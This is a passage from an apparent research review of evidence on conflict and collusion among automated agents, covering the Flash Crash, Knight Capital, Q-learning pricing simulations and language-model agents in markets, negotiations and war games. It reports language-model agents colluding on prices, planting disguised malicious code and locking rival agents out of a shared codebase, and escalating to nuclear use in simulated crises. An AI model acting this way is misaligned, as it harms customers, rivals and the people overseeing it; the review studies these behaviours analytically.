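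Worry about European debt had been pushing prices down since the morning, and buyers were withdrawing. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, where the value of waiting buy orders had fallen from nearly $6 billion earlier in the day to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the group had earlier spent more than five hours selling the same number of contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account.

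Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and avoid holding much at once. They soon built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally hold, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. Their trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. Volume was a poor guide to demand. If fast traders pass 10,000 contracts among themselves, no new buyer has appeared, but under the 9% rule the program sells another 900.

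The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders then began passing contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, although the fund's program went on selling until about 2:51.

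A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far. Once the systems paused, staff had to work out whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. It was reasonable for each firm to be cautious, but so many withdrew at once that there were no genuine buyers or sellers for some orders. Those orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's regulator later agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

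In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found no significant change in the relation between the fast programs' holdings and price movements while prices fell. They used records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, covering more than 15,000 accounts. Among the accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding little, they classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund was selling. The slower traders who did similar work, whom the economists call market makers, did change their behaviour.

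So the fast programs seem to have behaved much as they did on ordinary days, and that was not enough to absorb such a large sale. Some details are still disputed, including how the fund's program placed its orders. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never placed orders that could execute immediately, which would mean it waited for buyers and did not push the price down itself. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best available price.

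The high-frequency traders did anticipate price rises. Over the three days before the crash, they accounted for about 34% of the buying that accepted standing offers to sell, but about 58% just before a price rise. They behaved similarly on the day of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues think this fits a strategy of accepting outdated offers before slower traders can withdraw them. A program can do that by predicting the next price movement, without modelling the other traders' goals.

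The official account describes no threats, and no party made a commitment in order to win a concession. The fund's program did follow a rigid rule, but a commitment helps in bargaining only if the other side knows about it. If other traders had known the rule, the fund would probably have got worse prices. The crash is therefore evidence about feedback between programs and about many parties withdrawing at once.

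The five-second pause that worked on the day may not work in bargaining either. It helped because new buyers could arrive and traders could revise their orders. Two parties that had bound themselves to incompatible demands would gain little from a pause, since neither could change its demand.

### Knight Capital's faulty server

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to market, and a counter stopped it once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

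In July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Orders with that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server, where it kept trading because its counter no longer worked. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

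Other traders felt the effects of Knight's failure but did not cause it. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. If a fixed list of offers to buy and sell had replaced all the other traders, the eighth server would still have sent its orders. The same substitution would have changed the Flash Crash a great deal, because the fund's program was reacting to volume that other traders created.

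Knight's loss is a good argument for testing software and for limits that stop a runaway program. Although it happened in a market with many agents, it has almost nothing to do with conflict between them.

### Language-model agents in real use

Deployed language-model agents could in principle provide evidence much closer to the long-term worry, because they can read each other's messages, reason about each other's goals and make explicit demands. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in deployment inspired its test with the shared server software. This makes the test look less artificial. But Anthropic doesn't describe the behaviour or say how often it occurred, so it is unclear whether the deployed agents did anything as extreme as planting disguised malicious code.

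The agents in the Hugging Face break-in that Anderson cites were on the same side. Their success is a reason to worry about what groups of agents can do together, but it doesn't show how agents behave when they have incompatible goals.

Counts of such incidents also mean little unless we know how often agents had an opportunity to clash. In August 2026 Anthropic said that systems in which agents deal with one another as peers were still in their infancy. Agents already work together well when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a clear request and getting back a clear answer. When Anthropic scans open-source software for security flaws, it often gives separate agents separate pieces of code, so they don't need to interact. If a thousand agents worked this way for a year without clashing, we would still learn nothing about how they handle contradictory instructions.

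The mix of agents will differ too. Anthropic's test used copies of one model, which tend to act alike. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different histories and come from different developers. It isn't clear whether variety makes conflict more likely. Copies may find it easier to understand each other and agree on a truce, but they may also all try to lock each other out at the same moment.

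An incident is useful evidence about bargaining only if investigators have the agents' instructions, messages and permissions. Two agents may keep overwriting each other's files without either detecting the other, in which case the problem is miscoordination or an ordinary software fault. The incident would be much more relevant if one agent had inferred the other's goal, demanded that the other stop, and shown that it had already arranged to lock the files if the other refused.

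In trials with real goods, an agent that sells a bicycle too cheaply loses its owner money, but the two sides still reach an agreement. To find a bargaining failure, a researcher would also need to know the lowest price the seller would have accepted and the highest the buyer would have paid, and then look for failed deals in which the buyer's limit was at least as high as the seller's. A list of completed sales would leave out those cases.

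### How far real events can be generalised

Field data have two advantages over experiments. The stakes are real, so nobody can dismiss higher fuel margins or Knight's $460 million loss as products of a researcher's choice of payoffs. Field data also reduce the problem of evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is probably being tested and may behave differently. The problem matters a good deal for language models but little for fuel-pricing software.

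It is hard to tell why something happened in a deployed system, because nobody can run the German fuel market twice, once with programs that see their rivals' prices and once with programs that don't. Even the German study, which is about as careful as such work gets, cannot distinguish programs that learned to retaliate from stations that shared a supplier. The difference matters for later systems. If separate programs learned to sustain high prices without communicating, more capable learners might do so faster. If one supplier coordinated its customers, the main lesson is about that supplier's power and would apply just as well to a human consultant.

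Public records are also more likely to capture some kinds of harm than others. The economists could study German fuel prices because the law made every price change public, and the SEC could reconstruct Knight's failure because it regulates brokers. If one company's agent threatened another's in a private negotiation and the other gave in, the companies might have no reason to report it. A successful threat is particularly easy to miss because the agent that made it never has to carry it out.

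The finding most likely to apply to advanced AI is that automated systems can do serious damage before people can stop them. The E-mini lost more than 5% of its value in under five minutes, and Knight's staff took three quarters of an hour to stop their own system. Systems that act faster than people can investigate will still do so as they become more capable. Safeguards against a destructive conflict between such systems will therefore probably need to be in place before it starts. This applies whether the conflict would come from bluffing, a broken promise or a software fault, so it doesn't help predict which of these is likely.

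## Simulations: how learning algorithms come to charge high prices

Unlike the economists who studied German fuel prices, researchers who simulate a market can inspect the software and rerun the market under different conditions. They have shown many times that simple learning programs end up charging high prices without being told to, but they disagree about why. One explanation is that the programs retaliate against a rival that undercuts them, which makes undercutting unprofitable. Another is that undercutting would be profitable, but the programs have failed to learn this. Retaliation would be a simple version of the threats that advanced AI systems might make, whereas a failure to learn should disappear in more capable systems.

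### How Q-learning works

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate for its current situation, but sometimes it picks one at random, which can reveal that the action is better than its estimate.

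After each action, the program updates one cell. Suppose its estimate for charging a certain price was 6.00. It charges that price and earns 0.30, and the best action in the situation it now faces has an estimate of 6.20. Future profit counts for a little less than present profit, so the program multiplies 6.20 by a discount factor, say 0.95, and adds the 0.30 to get 6.19. It then moves its old estimate part of the way towards 6.19, say 15%, which makes the new estimate about 6.03.

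The program needs no knowledge of customers or competitors. If the rows of the table include the rival's last price, the program can learn that low-profit periods tend to follow its own price cuts. But the table doesn't represent the rival's goals.

### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave two such programs control of two competing firms that make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit. Each period, both programs simultaneously choose one of 15 prices, and they remember only the two prices from the period before. Each program's table therefore covers 225 situations and has 3,375 cells, one for each price in each situation. If the firms met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93. The programs begin by choosing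 at random and experiment less over time. Training ends when neither program's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

The economists measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what a monopolist would earn. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and amount of experimentation, and average profits were always between 70% and 90%. With the settings they studied most closely, the average was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

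High prices alone don't show that the programs punish price cuts, so the researchers tested for punishment. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory of past prices and so couldn't respond to a rival's price cut. The extra profit also fell to 16% when the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, which made later losses count for little.

In their best-known test, Calvano and colleagues waited until training had finished and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. If both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, the other dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The cut lowered the total discounted profit of the firm that made it by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The program forced to cut its price also kept it low in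 the following period, even though its rival's last price had been high. The researchers take this as a sign that the program anticipated the punishment.

The programs shared profits even when their interests differed. When one firm's costs were half the other's, the average profit gain was still 76%, and the less efficient firm got the larger proportional increase. This is the closest the experiment comes to bargaining, because the programs had to settle on one of many possible ways to divide the profits without communicating. They did so without getting stuck in a price war.

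### Why punishment can keep prices high

Suppose two firms each earn 5 a period while both keep their prices high. A firm that undercuts the other earns 8 for one period, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn 2 a period from then on. Undercutting therefore gains 3 now and loses 3 in every later period. If δ is the discount factor, the weight on next period's profit, those later losses are worth 3(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 3δ/(1 − δ) today. Undercutting therefore brings no net gain when δ is at least 0.5. Dividing the gain from undercutting by the gap between the highest and lowest profits gives the same threshold: (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5.

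Punishment doesn't have to last forever. If the other firm forgives after two periods, undercutting once costs 3δ + 3δ², and colluding is more profitable when δ is at least about 0.62. Shorter punishment deters only more patient firms, and in this example a single period would never be enough. With a discount factor of 0.95, the programs in the simulation were patient enough for a short price war to deter a price cut.

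A response that a program has learned in this way, like the fuel stations' price matching, is not a threat in the bargaining sense. The program gives no warning, so its rival learns of the punishment only when it happens. Punishing may not be costly either. In the example, once a firm expects its rival to charge a low price, its own best choice is also to charge a low price, so it doesn't need to commit to the punishment in advance.

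The programs also learn what to expect through repeated trial and error, which advanced AI systems could not do in their most dangerous disputes. With the main settings, random experimentation alone led each program to try every action in every situation about 20 times. Two systems capable of destroying each other could not fight 20 wars to learn what to expect. A threat between them would have to work the first time, so the target would have to reason about whether the other side would carry it out, and Q-learning does not include that reasoning.

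### Whether the programs have simply failed to learn

Punishment works only when programs have both memory and patience, so high prices among programs that lack either must have another cause. *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) found such prices in simulations of programs that sold identical products and either had no memory of past prices or maximized only current profit. In equilibrium, neither kind of program would charge more than cost, yet both settled on large margins. Prices fell to the competitive level when the programs that maximized only current profit used a better learning rule, which updated the profit estimate for every price after each period by working out what the other prices would have earned.

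Abada and Lambin give a similar explanation in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023). According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), they attribute the high prices to imperfect exploration rather than to sophistication in the algorithms. A program that stops experimenting too soon may keep charging a high price even when a lower one would earn more.

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied that some of this collusion is spurious and some is genuine. They traced the spurious kind to how Asker and colleagues made their programs explore. All the estimates started far too high, so trying a price lowered the estimate for that price, and the program moved on to another. It never experimented at random. Calvano and colleagues repeated the test with random experimentation in a market where the cost was 1 and the monopoly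 price was 2. Programs without memory now settled at about 1.07, the lowest price above cost that they could choose. Programs with memory and enough patience still earned more than 80% of monopoly profits, and they punished rivals that were forced to cut prices.

They also point out that the better learning rule isn't purely trial and error, because someone has to give the program information about how the market works. Even with that rule, collusion emerged among programs that could remember past prices and gave enough weight to future profits. This is good evidence against the claim that all the high prices are errors, but it doesn't show whether the programs that seem to punish price cuts are really following a punishment strategy.

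### Doubts about the punishment

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examines the strategies themselves by cutting the 15 prices down to two, the competitive price and the monopoly price. That leaves only 256 possible pairs of strategies, few enough to check each one, and three of them are equilibria. In the first, both firms always charge the low price. In the second, both charge the high price until one undercuts, and the low price forever after. In the third, both charge the high price if their last prices matched and the low price otherwise, so the punishment for undercutting is temporary.

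In 1,000 simulations, about 43% of pairs ended in one of the two equilibria with punishment. Another 4% always charged the low price, and 53% reached no equilibrium. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, which means that many of the high prices came from pairs that were not in an equilibrium with punishment.

The forced-cut test can't reliably tell these cases apart. In one of den Boer and colleagues' examples, Firm B responds when Firm A cuts its price, but A doesn't respond when B undercuts it. After cutting its own price, A keeps it low for one more period. If a researcher forces A to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, and A loses money overall. This looks exactly like successful punishment. But B could undercut A in every period and never face a response, so the high prices aren't an equilibrium.

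In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs on the full set of 15 prices. They reproduced the original pattern and found that a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then stopped all learning and ran several more tests on the same programs.

When one program was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, much as it would have if the first had cut its price. A cartel has no obvious reason to punish a member for charging more. Calvano and colleagues had already responded to an earlier version of this finding. They said that even standard punishment strategies respond to price increases, but agreed it was puzzling that programs would learn to do this by trial and error.

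Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable plan against each program, assuming that the program kept to its learned strategy. On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than continuing to collude. Only one pair was in equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its strategy. Calvano and colleagues had found that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium and that losses from imperfect play averaged only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the results differ because Calvano and colleagues checked one change at a time, starting from the usual prices, whereas a firm can do better by planning a series of changes. Their training also differed from the original, but when they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

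Finally, the researchers paired programs that had not trained against each other. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. When programs faced an opponent that would charge a high price until undercut and then punish forever, 77% undercut it within four periods. The programs' tables could represent a proper punishment rule, since the researchers wrote two such rules by hand in the same format, but training had not produced one.

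Calvano and colleagues had also tried new pairings, but let the programs keep learning. Profits fell from 85% of the possible gain to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. They also argue that the return to high prices is not purely mechanical. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which would be strange if they were simply drifting back to their earlier prices.

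Current evidence suggests that programs that train together learn responses that make the simplest kind of undercutting unprofitable. These responses don't deter a rival that can plan several steps ahead, and they mostly stop working against a rival the program didn't train with. Citing them as proof that learning programs discover how to threaten would therefore be misleading.

### Training time

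Even genuine collusion would matter little if programs took too long to learn it. With intermediate settings, the original programs needed 850,000 periods on average to finish training. *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* calculates that this would take more than three years at 30 price changes an hour, the most that Amazon's system allowed in 2020. Calvano and colleagues answer that prices begin to rise well before training ends, and that firms could do much of the training in a simulator before using a program in a real market.

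Den Boer and colleagues find that with a discount factor of 0.95 per period, everything a firm earns after period 165 adds up to less than 0.1% of its total discounted profit. During those first 165 periods, the programs choose almost entirely at random. The profits from collusion therefore come so late that they add almost nothing to the discounted profit the programs are meant to maximize. A discount factor closer to 1 would make later profits count, but in the two-price simulations the punishment equilibria disappeared as the factor approached 1.

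The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. It suggests that firms would need an explicit agreement to synchronise this closely. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) similarly finds that it is hard for every firm to earn high profits unless they all set up their programs in the same way. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing software.

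These are serious objections to using the simulations to predict what will happen in markets next year. They matter less to an argument about the long term, because learning speed is one of the things most likely to improve. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Frick in which a more advanced method learned to punish price cuts much faster than Q-learning, also without being told how the market worked.

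### High prices without punishment or error

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can arise without either punishment or a mistake, contrary to the assumption in the dispute so far. In the paper's model, one firm first installs a learning program with a "no-regret" guarantee, meaning that over time it does about as well as it would have with the best single fixed price. A second firm then chooses its pricing to make as much money as it can against that program.

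Suppose customers will pay up to 100, production costs nothing, and everyone buys from the cheaper firm. The second firm charges 40 on half of days, chosen at random, and 100 on the rest, whatever its rival does. If the learning program charges 39, it wins every customer and earns 39 a day. If it charges 99, it wins customers only when the second firm charges 100, but it earns 49.50 a day on average, so it learns to charge 99. On average, the second firm earns 20 a day and customers pay 69.50, whereas fierce competition would have brought the price close to zero.

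The second firm's prices don't depend on what the other firm does, so it can't be punishing anyone. The learning program hasn't made a mistake either, since 99 is the best reply to these prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices can be near the monopoly level even in equilibrium, when neither firm could gain by switching to another algorithm. They attribute this to commitment. Installing an algorithm binds a firm, at least for a while, to respond in a certain way, and the other firm can plan around that. But when both firms use certain common no-regret programs in the simplest version of the market, prices become competitive.

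This is closer to the bargaining problem than most of the pricing literature is, because one side gains by predicting how a committed opponent will respond. It also shows why banning programs that retaliate might not lower prices.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated Q-learning traders with private information about the value of an asset. As a group, such traders earn most if each trades cautiously, because large orders move the price and reveal what the traders know. The programs learned to trade cautiously without communicating, and Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happened, one through punishment and the other through error.

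In some conditions, the programs punished aggressive trading by trading aggressively themselves when price movements suggested that someone had placed unusually large orders. In other conditions, the programs shared a learning error. A large order that coincides with an unlucky price movement produces a large loss, so a program may lower its estimate of large orders and stop placing them. It then gets no further results that could correct the estimate. An error caused by a lucky result is less lasting, because the program keeps placing large orders until later results correct it. Programs with the same bias all become too cautious, and they all profit as a result.

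Random trades by other people make punishment harder, because the programs can't tell whether a rival moved the price. But these trades also produce the bad luck that causes the learning error. Since both mechanisms lead to high profits, a researcher who saw only the profits could easily credit the programs with a strategy they didn't have.

### What greater capability would change

If programs charge high prices because they overlook profitable price cuts, better learners should find those cuts, and prices should fall. Asker and colleagues' results with short-sighted programs fit this prediction. Den Boer and colleagues also cite a study by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which more sophisticated algorithms moved towards competitive prices. High prices that result from this kind of error give no reason to expect advanced AI systems to collude, let alone make threats.

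Other experiments suggest the opposite. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) finds that two methods of deep reinforcement learning, which replace the table with a neural network, also reach high prices without being told to. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes several similar results, including programs that respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices. But given the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a price war after a forced cut is weak evidence of a punishment strategy. To check for one, someone would have to repeat their tests on the deep-learning programs, especially calculating the best plan against each program and pairing programs that were not trained together.

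Real punishment could become more deliberate as agents become more capable. A capable agent could work out in advance how long a price war must last to deter undercutting, without punishing a rival that raises its prices. It could also explain its policy to a stranger before the stranger acted. The learned response would then be much more like a threat, because the agent would be announcing the harm beforehand and the other side would have to decide whether to believe it.

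High prices that result from commitment would probably also survive if either side were more intelligent, because the incentives behind them would remain. In the model of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the second firm does better the more accurately it predicts the first firm's program. The first firm profits too, so it has little reason to change its program.

Each program had learned to sustain high prices with its own partner, but two programs trained with different partners mostly failed to do so together. This is the result most relevant to conflict, as opposed to collusion. It is a little like Kokotajlo's story of two AGIs that go to war because they adopted different definitions of bullying, but the cause is probably different. A Q-learning program has had little experience outside its usual prices, so the entries in its table for other prices are mostly noise and it responds badly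 to anything unfamiliar. Kokotajlo's AGIs understand the situation perfectly well but have bound themselves to incompatible rules, so better learning would not help them, although it would help the pricing programs.

### Earlier experiments with social dilemmas

Many of the experiments that Clifton's 2020 agenda built on used social dilemmas, games with the same conflict of incentives as the prisoner's dilemma. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents, each run by a small neural network, to play games on a simple grid. In one game, the agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other agent. They learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. In another, the agents hunted prey and earned more if both were near the prey when it was caught.

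Larger networks became more aggressive in the apple game and more cooperative in the hunting game. Leibo and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning complicated behaviour, which meant aiming at a moving opponent in the first game and hunting together in the second. So even among these small systems, more capable agents did not always cooperate better.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Foerster and colleagues tried to improve cooperation with a learning rule in which each agent accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the other learns next. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners ended up defecting, while pairs using the new rule mostly learned a version of tit for tat, in which an agent cooperates as long as the other does and answers defection with defection. The basic method assumes that each agent can see the other's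 internal parameters, but Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates them from behaviour.

The behaviours these agents learned have mostly not carried over to language models, which have learned about price wars from human writing and can discuss them with competitors. The Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on high prices, while Anthropic's language-model sellers fixed prices within a few rounds. The games have carried over much better, as have methods such as forcing one agent to deviate or introducing an unfamiliar agent, because researchers can use them on any agent that makes choices. Learning from rewards is also still used, as one stage in training language models, so developers could still unintentionally teach a model to retaliate.

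## Experiments: language-model agents in markets, disputes and crisis games

Unlike Q-learning programs, language models can argue, make offers and issue threats in words. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested them in markets, disputes and simulated wars. Most of these experiments compared several models on the same task, so they are the closest thing to a direct test of how conflict changes as models become more capable.

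### Competing sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on GPT-4 settled on high prices although nobody had told them to collude. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents competed as sellers. Each paid the same wholesale price, 10, and tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition pushes the price down to about 10.

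Within one round of getting a private channel, one of the agents said that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the sellers watched a public board of listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but it is harder to judge. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they were competing hard, and Anthropic doesn't report how far above 10 the matched prices were.

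The sellers' agreement on minimum prices wasn't binding, so any of them could have undercut the others. Copies of one model may break such an agreement even if they act alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same moment and ruined their joint earnings.

### Three agents, one codebase

Some episodes of the dispute over the server software ended in a truce or a lockout, and in others all but one agent gave up. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of episodes unresolved after four hours.

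Mythos 5's 98% truce rate measures only how episodes ended. Anthropic warns that in some episodes one agent locked the others out before making peace, and the rate apparently includes these. Scoring each episode by its worst act would make the Mythos models look less peaceful.

A lockout is easy to reverse. An agent that has taken away a rival's access can restore it and apologise, as several did. If the first forceful act had destroyed something permanently, the agents' later willingness to make peace would have helped much less.

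Many of the truces also depended on people. The agents cleaned up their malicious code, explained the conflict in a shared file and asked a human to step in. This was sensible, because the conflict probably came from a mistake in their instructions. Two AI systems acting for rival governments would have a real conflict of interest and might have nobody above them to ask.

### Negotiation

Language-model agents nearly always reach a deal in ordinary negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations in which the parties had private information. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, ignoring delay. They took almost three rounds on average, whereas fully rational bargainers with the same information would have taken 1.25. The lost time was the main source of loss, destroying between 21% and 34% of the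 possible gains, depending on how impatient the parties were.

Some delay is unavoidable when parties have private information, because holding out is one way for a party to prove that it can wait. The figure of 1.25 rounds already accounts for this, so the delay beyond that looks like poor bargaining, which better agents might avoid.

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this idea in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided up items, bargained over a treaty or allocated a public budget. The researchers measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. More capable agents increased the joint gain but also took more from weaker opponents.

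Suppose two weak agents create 80 units of value and split them evenly. If a stronger agent replaces one of them, the total might rise to 100 and the split might become 65 to 35. The bargain creates more value, but the weaker side gets 5 units less than before. According to Zhang and colleagues, the change from fair to exploitative play happens within the range of current leading models. Capability gaps affected treaty bargaining less than the other two games. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that greater capability no longer had a consistent effect when competition was intense, and that giving a model more time to reason did not reliably improve its results.

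*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) likewise found that stronger models consistently got more out of weaker ones. But in the supply-chain negotiations, which company had made a model predicted which side gained better than the model's capability rank did. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a mid-sized model, with 30 billion parameters, captured more than twice the share of the available gains that far larger models did, including GPT-5.4, after being trained with rewards for the money it made in negotiations.

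This training result makes the high agreement rates less reassuring. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents built on GPT-4o tended to make concessions to get their proposals accepted. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could usually say what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use that knowledge from one turn to the next. Agents like these will rarely walk away from a deal. But companies have good reason to train their agents to hold out for more, and two agents trained that way may fail to agree more often than two accommodating ones.

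### Attack or wait

In Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents could attack or do nothing in each period, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes were attacking while the other did nothing, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. This is a security dilemma, in which an agent that wants peace may still attack because it fears that the other will. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, divided equally among GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. Each agent played against copies of itself.

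| Version of the game | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in period 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents, known to last 10 periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents, unknown length, public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

There were 18 fewer wars when the agents could send messages, and the number that began in period 1 also fell by 18. An agent could read the other's messages only from the next period onwards, so the whole reduction came before anyone had read one. This suggests that the agents did not talk each other out of fighting. Perhaps they expected talking to help, or perhaps a prompt that mentioned messages made cooperation seem more appropriate.

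War broke out in every game of known length, but this result is also harder to interpret than it looks, because several agents used backward induction, reasoning from the end of the game to the beginning. Nobody can retaliate after period 10, so both agents will attack then. Holding back in period 9 therefore seems to gain nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

This argument works in the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in this game an attack also ends play, and Chupilkin told the agents only how the outcomes ranked. Suppose payoffs add up over time, and a surprise attack is worth 4, a peaceful period 3, a mutual attack 2 and suffering an attack 0. An agent that keeps the peace in period 9 and fights in period 10 gets 3 + 2 = 5. Attacking in period 9 instead gets it only 4. With these numbers, peace until the last period is an equilibrium. The agents seem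 to have repeated a textbook argument without checking that it applied.

The frequency of war also varied widely by model. Across all versions of the game, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 75% for the smaller GPT-5 Mini and 32.5% for Sonnet. Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-agent game, but all its games ended in war when it was told how long they would last. Testing it only on the basic game would have made it look peaceful.

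### Simulated nuclear crises

In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, several language models tended to escalate in simplified military and diplomatic scenarios. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied longer crises in a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On every turn, each leader announced an intention and simultaneously chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

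At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side stepped back only 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time once the weapons had been used. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a simulated accident turned into full-scale war. Nuclear actions had a 5–15% chance of escalating by accident, and the opponent couldn't tell that the escalation was accidental.

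GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated, but it won six of its eight games with one. Its opponents had learned to predict restraint, and Gemini's output twice mentioned GPT-5.2's habit of not following through just before GPT-5.2 struck. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

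A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, although each side regarded the other's threats as credible. This result counts against the idea that credible threats keep the peace, but it comes from a single game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible, and they played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

The rules explain some of this aggression. Each turn, territory went to whichever side had taken the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead won the game. A leader that made a concession therefore moved closer to defeat and got nothing in return. One side's territorial gain was also always the other's loss, so apart from avoiding mutual destruction, Payne's game offered few settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting. The unused concessions therefore don't show that the models would refuse a deal that was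 good for them.

The better evidence comes from the models' predictions of their opponents, which were detailed and often accurate but failed when the opponent had most reason to change its behaviour. An opponent's past restraint is weak evidence about what it will do when it is about to lose, and this would be true for more capable systems too.

### High-stakes dilemmas

A few elaborate games can't show how models behave across many kinds of problem. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios. They had GPT-5.1 turn risks from a catalogue of AI risks into stories, each with the structure of one of six simple games. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Each model played both sides.

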